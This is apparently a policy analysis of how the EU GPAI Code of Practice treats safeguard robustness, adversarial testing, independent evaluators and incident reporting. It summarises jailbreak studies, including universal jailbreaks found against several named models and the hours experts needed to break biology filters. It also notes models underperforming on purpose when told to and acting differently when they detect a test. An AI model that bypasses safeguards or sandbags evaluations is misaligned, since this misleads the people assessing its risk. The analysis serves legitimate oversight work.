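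The phrase is more plausibly a warning. The Code lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. Fine-tuning, one of the two attacks that Measure 5.1 names, is easiest for someone who has the parameters.

Commitment 5 settles most of the disagreement, because it requires the same acceptable level of risk however the provider releases the model. The release strategy only affects which safeguards can achieve that. If people can easily remove a downloadable model's refusals, the provider should assess the model more or less as if it had none. The case for release then depends on what the model can't do, either because it was never capable enough or because the developer left dangerous material out of the training data and people can't easily put it back.

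A provider that can't make that case has to withhold the parameters, at least at first. One of the Code's eight examples is not making the parameters available for download "initially", so that the provider can learn from a more limited release. The caution makes sense because a provider can't change the copies that other people have saved, whereas it can quickly add a filter to its own service.

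### Is "sufficiently robust" circular?

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust", which means robust enough to keep risk acceptable. Because the signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk, critics can argue that a safeguard only has to satisfy the company that built it, and that any filter will pass if the criteria are loose enough.

An invented calculation shows how much of this is true. A company estimates the expected number of serious attacks per year that its model would enable:

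expected attacks = N × (1 − f) × h

Here N is the number of malicious people who try to use the model, f is the share of them that the filter stops, and h is the chance that someone who gets through carries out a serious attack. The company estimates h at 0.1% and accepts at most 0.05 expected attacks a year, or one every 20 years. It can choose between a filter that stops 90% of these people and a cheaper one that stops 60%.

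| Filter | Expected attacks if 100 people try | Expected attacks if 300 people try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 90% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Stops 60% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If the company expects 100 people to try but 300 do, the cheaper filter will seem sufficient but won't meet the company's own criterion. The company chose the limit of 0.05, but it can only estimate how many people want to misuse its model, how many of them get past the filter and how dangerous they are. Others can show that these estimates are wrong, so the charge of circularity applies only to the limit.

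If the company doesn't know whether 100 or 300 people will try, the more cautious choice is the better filter, which is sufficient either way. The duty to include a safety margin supports that choice more strongly than the precautionary principle in recital (g) does, because the only stated consequence of that principle is about identifying risks.

The circularity returns if the company raises its limit to 0.2. Both filters then pass in every column of the table, and better estimates wouldn't change that. Anyone who objected would have to find a limit in the Code that the company didn't set.

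### Looking for a limit outside the company

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is one guide to how lawyers might do this. DG CNECT is the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and the EU's Publications Office dates the report to 28 October 2026. The report covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, so it doesn't settle any questions about filters. But it deals with measures that contain the word "appropriate", which has a single definition throughout the chapter, and its method can be applied elsewhere.

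DG CNECT interprets a provision by looking at the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should leave a provision with some practical effect.

The wording of Measure 5.1 partly supports a limit set outside the company. The glossary defines best practice by what providers accept, and acceptance criteria as what signatories "use to decide". Its definition of "appropriate", which recital (i) obliges signatories to use, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, only on whether the safeguard is suitable and necessary for mitigating the risk. But the definition covers the relation between the safeguard and its purpose, not how far the risk has to fall, and the company with the limit of 0.2 is exploiting that gap.

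The surrounding text mostly favours the provider. The rules on theft are detailed, so the open wording on misuse looks like a decision to leave room for judgement.

The Code's purpose supports a stricter reading, and recital (i) gives that purpose particular weight. The Code's overarching objective includes "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights". A company that accepted a serious attack every five years, when a better filter was available at modest cost, would have trouble describing that as a high level of protection. The objective also includes support for innovation, so it can rule out reckless limits but doesn't identify the right one.

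A provider can defend the circular reading against an objection based on the principle of *effet utile*. The objection is that signatories already promise in Measure 4.2 not to proceed unless the risk meets their criteria, so Measure 5.1 would repeat that promise if "sufficiently robust" meant only that the risk meets those criteria. The provider can reply that Measure 5.1 has a different effect because it determines which kind of performance counts. For example, a filter might block 99.9% of straightforward requests for weapons advice but fail against every known jailbreak. Under Measure 5.1, the provider could not rely on the filter's high average performance. The measure would therefore have a practical effect even if the provider set the acceptable level of risk.

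Under recital (c), the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should be "proportionate to the risks". Most of the recital concerns scrutiny and paperwork, but this wording ties mitigation to the risks themselves rather than to the company's criteria. Two models that pose the same danger should therefore need safeguards of roughly the same strength, whatever their providers wrote in their Frameworks. This gives the AI Office a legal argument for comparing providers' limits. But if every company had a loose limit, proportionality would require only that the more dangerous models had better safeguards.

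DG CNECT also notes that the measures in Commitment 8 reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Borrowing from those industries would give Measure 5.1 a standard that AI companies hadn't set, but this would be harder than it was for Commitment 8. Boards and audit functions are much the same in banks and software companies, while no other industry has long experience of stopping people from persuading a machine to help them. The glossary also recognises as best practice only what providers of the most advanced AI models accept, so methods from aviation or nuclear power would have to qualify as state of the art or as something more innovative.

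The report also offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which already lists arrangements that a company can adopt to comply. A checklist for Measure 5.1 would have only the eight examples to start from, and a company could adopt all eight and still have a filter that fails. The AI Office could supply the missing detail by publishing guidance on what counts as sufficiently robust for each risk. Signatories would have to follow that guidance when interpreting the Code.

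## What adversarial testing has to show

Before a company can call a filter "sufficiently robust", it needs to know roughly how many attackers get past it, which it learns mainly from tests. Under Measure 3.2, signatories test their models with methods that are at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues give question sets, simulations, human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as examples. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The tests must also cover every kind of input and output that matters for the risk. For example, testing only typed requests isn't enough if people could use photographs to get dangerous help from a model.

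The detailed requirements in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment a company carries out before release, but not to the lighter tests during development. When the Code came out, CSET considered its measures much more rigorous than companies' practices at the time. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

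### Accurate, realistic and repeatable

Signatories must run their tests with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the situation tested. Companies can show this by keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, and hiding from graders which version of the model wrote an answer. They can also read the transcripts. If a software fault cut off the model's answers in 50 of 1,000 attempted jailbreaks, an automatic count would record 50 successful blocks, and only someone who read the output would notice the mistake.

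External validity means that a test result indicates reasonably well what happens outside the test. A team that attacks a filter only in English learns little about how well it stops attacks in other languages. The glossary suggests that companies document how the test differs from real use and how varied the test conditions were.

A result is reproducible if other researchers can get a consistent one from the same data, code and conditions. Publishing successful jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Code lets a company release its data and code securely to the AI Office instead. It would also need to keep a copy of the model and filters as tested, so that others could still check the result after the company had fixed the weaknesses.

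### Trying as hard as an attacker would

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers can give the model more computing time, connect it to better tools, fine-tune it or improve their prompts. They must match both the skills of the misuse actors in the company's own risk scenarios and the way people will use the model. If a company plans to let its model run code, or knows that customers use similar models that way, the testers need equivalent tools.

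The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much the set-up around a model can change a test result. The institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. When its staff improved the software and tools around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text as the old one needed. An attacker with the better tools would therefore pay roughly an eighth as much for the same performance, and a company that tested with the worse tools would underestimate its model.

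Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can do this when instructed to. It found no signs of models doing it unprompted in more than 2,700 transcripts, although in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. A model that refuses more often when it detects a test would make its refusals look more reliable than they are.

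A company's testing techniques must be at least state of the art, even if its scenario assumes a weak attacker. The scenario has more influence on how long testers keep trying, but Appendix 3.2 gives no figure for this.

### How much testing a safeguard needs

Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test its safeguards, including under attack. The testing must be "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to how much the company's decision to accept the risk depends on particular safeguards.

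A hypothetical company is assessing the risk that its small model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It takes a version that doesn't refuse requests, fine-tunes it on biology texts and connects it to search tools. Novices who use this version still do no better at a harmless stand-in task than novices with a web browser, so the company decides that the model can't give meaningful help and the risk is acceptable. The model also has refusal training, but a short test of the refusals is enough because somebody who got past them would gain very little.

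In the same study, the large model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 40%. Its company wants to release it anyway because a filter blocks dangerous answers. Because every weakness in the filter now matters, skilled testers have to attack it for a long time, with many kinds of request and through every route customers can use to reach the model.

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
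| Why the company accepts the risk | The model can't give meaningful help | The filter keeps people from getting the help |
| What needs the most thorough testing | The model's abilities, with refusals removed | The filter, under attack |
| What would undo the argument | A better way of bringing out the model's abilities | A reliable jailbreak |

Testing the small model takes at least as much work overall. Its company can do less jailbreak testing but has to be very thorough about elicitation, since one overlooked ability would invalidate its case.

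A company describes its own reliance on safeguards, and has a reason to understate it to reduce testing. The Model Report makes this difficult because the company must compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. If the risk is low with safeguards but serious from the fully elicited model, the safeguards account for the difference, and the company can't plausibly claim that they matter little.

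Most companies combine several safeguards, and testing each one separately can be misleading. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. A company that relies on combined safeguards therefore needs to test them together.

Appendix 3.3 also requires companies to consider whether people have already bypassed a safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to become more or less effective, so a test result isn't enough on its own. If researchers publish new jailbreaks every few months, a company that tested its filter in March has to consider how well the filter will work in September.

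### The people who run the tests

Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, because a person who is good at jailbreaks may not know whether the extracted instructions would work in a laboratory, and a virologist may not be able to get past the filter. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and well-regarded testing method, and three years of work in the field.

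The company must give its testers adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers often call this the "helpful-only" version because they have not trained it to refuse. Without it, testers can't easily tell whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or has been trained to refuse, and the company can't make the comparison required for the Model Report. This version is also the most dangerous one to lose, so the company must protect it during the tests.

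Testers also need enough computing power, engineering support and time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design the test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. METR's template calls for thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards against biological misuse. One person working eight hours a day has 160 hours in 20 days, so a company would need about 13 full-time testers to reach even 2,000. The Code's 20-day figure is only an example and applies to tests of all kinds, so it is a weak defence for a company whose whole case depends on one filter.

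### Independent evaluators

Companies can't rely on their own staff alone. Appendix 3.5 requires them to have independent external evaluators test the model too, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model for the risk in question.
- The company can't find qualified evaluators, even though it started looking early (for example with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the ones it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

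Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code doesn't rule out payment, so a research group that earns a small part of its income from a developer could probably still qualify, but one that depends on that developer's fees probably couldn't.

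The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. With that data, it could fix only the weaknesses they had tested and leave similar ones open. The company must include any available reports from the evaluators in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no evaluators, it must show that one of the exceptions applied.

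The second exception could become a loophole if few organisations are qualified, or if nobody agrees on what "qualified" means. The AI Office has started to work on that. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the standards that external evaluators should meet. Selection depended partly on their experience in testing models, including how well safeguards work.

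At an online workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026. The participants were positive overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

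The AI Office describes the result as its current view, which may change as the field develops. The Office chose organisations with a record of testing models or writing about it to give feedback, so some participants may have been commenting on how the Office would score them. A score for evaluators would help the Office decide whose results to trust, but not which results are good enough.

### What published tests have found

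No published test of safeguards claims to follow Appendix 3 in full, but several show what skilled attackers can do.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by late 2025. With these jailbreaks, its staff could reliably get answers that broke the developer's rules, and these were nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

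The institute compared the effort needed to break the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Most of the progress has been in biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the figures at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. For the Code, this means that a company can't argue that a model will resist misuse better because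 it is more capable.

The institute doesn't name the two systems it compared, and it measures success by whether the model complied. A model that complies may still give wrong advice, or advice that a novice couldn't follow. The seven-hour figure also depends on who did the work, and another team might have taken three hours or 30.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report a larger, fixed-design test that they ran for the research organisation FAR.AI. In June and July 2026, they tested seven models from four companies on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). They drew 1,000 combinations of known jailbreak techniques largely at random, and an experienced tester chose 500 more. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at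 least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The seventh model was Grok 4.3, xAI's predecessor to Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model had at least as many as the older one. A company that reported only its biology results would have shown a clear improvement, although the overall results were mixed.

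*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) seems to contradict part of this table. The study used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. On the part of the test that allows the closest comparison, the attacks' success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. The round on Fable 5.1 used a different attacking model, so its higher rate may partly reflect a better attacker.

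Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. A model can give a harmful answer to one request in 40 even if no single method works on most requests. The 2026 study also included attacks with repeated rounds, which Timm and colleagues left out. Under the Code, a company could honestly report either "no universal jailbreak found" or "attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time" about the same model, and the two statements would leave very different impressions.

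### What a test without a break proves

Timm and colleagues warn that a clean result on their test does not guarantee security. Their own figures help to show why.

The researchers' techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they tried 1,000 at random. If none of the 1,000 works, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the share that would work is about 0.37%, as in the calculation for Provider A's filter, or up to 370,000 combinations out of 100 million. This is only a rough guide because the researchers spread their sample evenly across the main types of attack. But a sample of this size with no successful attacks could still leave a very large number of jailbreaks undiscovered, and an attacker needs only one.

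When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic graders had also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers. If the misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. They probably aren't, since a very effective jailbreak tends to produce answers that are easy to recognise. Still, the graders' errors are more likely to have made the counts too low than too high.

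The choice of attacks matters most. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They note that such methods can work best against the strongest defences. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A model can therefore pass the FAR.AI test in July and still be vulnerable to an attack that was already public.

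A clean result still has value. The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two other models, so the test could clearly find weaknesses. A company that tests only its own model and finds nothing can't be sure whether its filter is strong or its testers are weak. It could find out by giving the same testers a model with known weaknesses, or by planting a weakness in its own. The Code doesn't require this check, but it would be an easy way to support the claim that a test has internal validity.

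If experienced testers fail to bypass the safeguards after several weeks, an amateur working alone for a weekend is unlikely to succeed. Their failure is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a well-funded group with six months, or an amateur who copies a published method.

### Making results comparable

The AI Office will receive test results from companies that have chosen their own questions, attackers and measures of success. Some outside researchers have tried to measure models on a common scale.

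*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which is built around the four risks named in the Code. The researchers ran 1,188 questions from 19 public tests on 18 models. Because developers may have trained on the published questions, the index scores only altered versions. The researchers reworded each question and also placed it in a simulated work situation where the model is under pressure to do the task. A higher score means safer behaviour.

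Anthropic's models scored highest, with 73.5 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI's with 67.5. Mistral AI's scored lowest, with 17.9. The dashboard can also count only a model's worst response to each question, which lowered the models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. The worst case is arguably more relevant to misuse than an average, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

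Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The dashboard combines the safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as follows:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 55, and a weaker model has scores of 60 and 15. If *w* is 0, only safety counts, and the first model leads by 80 to 60. If *w* is 0.5, the weaker model leads by about 71 to 60. The reasoning is similar to that for the small model in the earlier example, since a model that can't do much needs less protection. But the index measures general ability, while the Code is about the ability to cause a particular kind of harm.

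The automatic grading seems reasonably reliable, since two AI judges agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In a check of the altered questions, 83% still tested the same harm as the original. Questions on manipulation did worst in that check, so the scores for that risk are the least certain. Manipulation scores are also the lowest of the four risks for seven of the nine companies. Among the misuse risks, a common measure would be most useful for manipulation, because the FAR.AI test doesn't cover it.

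Emmerson and colleagues state that their index is neither a complete measure of systemic risk nor a measure of legal compliance. It is also limited as a test of safeguards, because rewording a question isn't the same as attacking a filter. xAI's models score higher than Google's on the index, at 59.6 against 50.9, yet Timm and colleagues found more universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 than in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison isn't exact, because the index combines several models from a company. But a company could do well on the index and still have a filter that fails under the "adversarial pressure" mentioned in Measure 5.1.

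Readers may also read too much into such scores. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 understood what it did not represent.

Timm and colleagues propose a pass mark called the Minimal Standard. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with cyber-attacks or mass-casualty weapons in response to any known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set of techniques. They argue that failing proves a model's safeguards are not state of the art, because several developers already use defences that would prevent the failures. In the Code's terms, defences that several leading developers already use are closer to best practice than to the state of the art, which would make a failure more serious. The standard has no legal force, though, and a company could object that FAR.AI chose both the attacks and the 75%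 threshold.

### A standard for the test, but no score to reach

Appendix 3 sets requirements for the test but not for its result, so a well-measured failure rate of 30% satisfies it as well as one of 0.1%. Suppose the AI Office reads in a Model Report that skilled testers needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. Under Appendix 3, it can ask whether the testers were skilled enough and had the right access and enough time. But the appendix gives it no basis for calling seven hours too short, so it has to judge the result against the company's own argument that the safeguards are adequate. If the company claimed that experts would need hundreds of hours to break the filter, and that its monitoring would catch them first, the result refutes that claim. If the company assumed that experts could succeed within a day but novices couldn't, the result is consistent with its argument, and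 the Office would then have to ask whether novices could copy the experts.

Appendix 3.3 is good evidence for the reading in which each company sets and defends its own standard, because even the amount of testing depends on the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The rest of the appendix is mostly about doing the work properly, which supports the procedural reading. The appendix gives the least support to the results reading, although no result can be enforced without accurate tests.

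A developer could meet a maximum failure rate, or a rule of "no universal jailbreak found", by testing with weak attacks. None of the systems that the UK AI Security Institute had tested by late 2025 would have passed the second rule with its staff as the attackers, but some might have passed with weaker testers. FAR.AI avoids this problem by specifying both the attacks and the threshold, but developers can train their models against a fixed set of attacks, and new techniques soon make the set outdated. Timm and colleagues plan to revise their standard for that reason.

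Any AI Office guidance on robustness would need the same regular updates. Without such guidance, the Office can reject a poor test under Appendix 3, but it has to rely on the company's own criteria or the words "sufficiently robust" in Measure 5.1 to object to a bad result from a good test.

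## What a broken safeguard means for compliance

A filter that passes every test before release can still fail a week later, and the Code doesn't treat that failure as a breach in itself. If it did, every developer whose safeguards the UK AI Security Institute had tested by late 2025 would have been in breach, since the institute got past all of them. The safety margin the Code requires for safeguards that fail would also be pointless.

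A jailbreak can still count against a company in two ways. It may show that the case for releasing the model was poor from the start, for instance because the testers missed an obvious attack. It can also oblige the company to reassess the risk, update its documents or withdraw the model, and the company may respond badly.

### How the company finds out

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. They must gather information on whether its risks may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must consider eleven listed methods but need not use them all. Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), anonymous reporting channels and monitoring of public forums are among those that would pick up jailbreaks.

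Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the released model, unless it is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can compare the two to see how much capability a jailbreak unlocks.

The company may not sue these evaluators or otherwise retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, as publishing a working jailbreak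 for biological weapons likely would.

Hobbyists who jailbreak the public product may not have this protection. The Code protects "independent external evaluators" without defining "evaluator", but the passage is about people the company has selected. Hobbyists also lack an obvious route to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, the whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and the third channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Hobbyists will therefore usually have to tell the company or publish what they found.

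### What the company has to reconsider

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Such grounds exist, for example, when a safeguard has become, or is likely to become, materially less effective. A signatory may therefore have to reassess before anyone attacks its own model, such as when a new technique defeats a competitor's filter that works the same way.

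Measure 7.6 likewise requires the signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for calling the risks acceptable. The signatory had to list in advance the conditions under which that justification would fail, so the wording of those conditions matters. If it listed "a universal jailbreak for biology becomes public" and that happens, it has to update the report. A vaguer condition would leave more room to argue about whether an update is required.

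An update requires a new full assessment, although the company can reuse the parts of the old one that are still sound. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and normally has to send the report within five business days of confirming the update. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the company must finish the update before it releases the change. A stronger filter that fixes a jailbreak shouldn't have to wait for the update, because it was the jailbreak that made the update necessary.

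Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, a smaller AI system that flags dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let harmless uses through. If a deliberate change like that made the classifier much easier to bypass, the company would need to update its Model Report before making the change.

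If the new assessment shows the risk is no longer acceptable, the rule against proceeding applies, and the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

These duties fit the self-set standard best, because damage to the company's own argument triggers them. The procedural reading explains the reassessments well but the duty to withdraw a model less well, because that duty depends on the remaining risk and can't be met by paperwork.

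### When is a bypass "material"?

The Code doesn't define "materially", so companies have to decide which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
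- how easily others can find or obtain it.

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it is rated 0 whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would be rated 0 today because scanners now detect it.

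The scale would help a company explain to the AI Office why it did or didn't update its Model Report. But it covers only cyber-attacks, and a jailbreak's rating can fall because rival models have improved, which raises the same problem as a marginal-risk clause. Even a jailbreak with a low rating could undermine a company's justification if the company had claimed that nobody would get past its filter.

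### Serious incidents and near misses

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Under the Act, whose definitions prevail over the Code's, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention. A company might therefore dispute its duty to report a breach that caused none of these harms.

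| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, with an exception for exceptional circumstances. Involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Signatories must also look for incidents themselves, for instance in police and media reports.

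The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root-cause analysis, which can come later, must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", including jailbreaks.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that somebody used its model to break into a hospital's network. Its first report is due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 30 April, meaning that it has acted to repair the harm and reduce the risk, its final report is due by 29 June. The AI Office might wait 120 days for the full explanation of how the attacker got past the safeguards, although the company must include what it knows in each update.

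A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. A near miss can be grounds for reassessing the Framework or updating the Model Report, and if a serious incident happens later, the company must include any relevant patterns of near misses in its report on that incident.

Under recital (j), reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital removes one reason to stay silent, but it doesn't promise immunity, and a root-cause analysis that describes an obvious hole in a filter is still evidence about the filter.

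The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). There is less guidance on which incidents to report. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents cover high-risk AI systems but not the separate reporting duty on providers of models with systemic risk.

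### A published jailbreak that harms nobody

If a researcher posts a prompt that gets a model to explain how to write malicious software, and nobody appears to have used it for an attack, the company must take the jailbreak into account and work out how much it unlocks. It doesn't have to file a serious incident report, because there was no harm. The definition of a near miss is loose enough that the jailbreak could arguably count as one, but the practical question would still be whether the case for releasing the model holds.

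If the company predicted in its Model Report that people would find jailbreaks of this kind, and relied on monitoring to catch attackers, its case that the safeguards are adequate may well still be valid. It could fix the weakness and carry on. If it relied on the filter to stop nearly everyone, it would have to update the report.

### A repeatable way past a biological-weapons filter

The case is more serious when a method reliably gets instructions for a dangerous pathogen out of a model whose release depended on its filter. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped 90 of 100 malicious users left 0.01 expected attacks a year, below the limit of 0.05. Now suppose everyone who knows the new method gets past the filter.

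| People who know the method | People who get through | Expected attacks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 55 | 0.055 |

The risk stays within the limit until about 44 of the 100 know the method. But the company can't count them, and a method can spread quickly, so the cautious assumption is that everybody will soon know it. The company would then have to reassess its Framework, update the Model Report and restrict the model until a fix works, unless other safeguards keep the risk acceptable. For example, it could limit biology questions to vetted users. It would also have to check its other models that use the same filter.

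Whether the company was already in breach depends partly on how hard the method was to find. If a competent tester would have found it in an afternoon, the testing before release probably fell short. If finding it took a technique nobody had foreseen, the company can argue that its filter was sufficiently robust at launch. That doesn't excuse leaving the flaw unfixed, because Commitment 5 requires appropriate safeguards "along the entire model lifecycle".

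### A real attack with the model's help

If someone carries out a deadly attack with the model's help, the company must send its first report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days if the attack also causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The incident may also be grounds for updating the Model Report.

The attack doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because the company could have been unlucky. If it had estimated 0.05 attacks a year, exactly its limit, and the estimate was correct, there was about a 5% chance of at least one attack in the first year. If the true rate was 0.5, the chance was about 39%. An attack in the first year is about eight times as likely at the higher rate, so it is good evidence that the company underestimated the risk.

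A serious incident may not involve a broken safeguard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites cases in which general-purpose AI helped people plan attacks with explosives. An attacker could ask only questions that look harmless, and the model would answer them as intended. The company might still have to report any deaths, even though conventional explosives aren't among the Code's four specified risks.

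| Duty | Published jailbreak, no harm | Repeatable bypass of a biology filter | Real attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take it into account in monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reassess the Framework | If safeguards are materially less effective | Almost certainly | If it suggests that the risk is unacceptable |
| Update the Model Report | If it undermines the case for release | Yes, if the release depended on the filter | Yes, unless the case for release is clearly unaffected |
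| Restrict, withdraw or recall | If the risk is no longer acceptable | Probably, until a fix works | If the risk is no longer acceptable |
| File a serious incident report | No | No, unless somebody used it to cause serious harm | Yes, within 2 to 15 days |

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a reported jailbreak. The suspension resembles a withdrawal under the Code, but it followed a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

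Amazon researchers found prompts that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

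Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If its account is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, so the Code probably wouldn't have required a recall either. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting the model back on sale. Neither of its statements mentions the Code.

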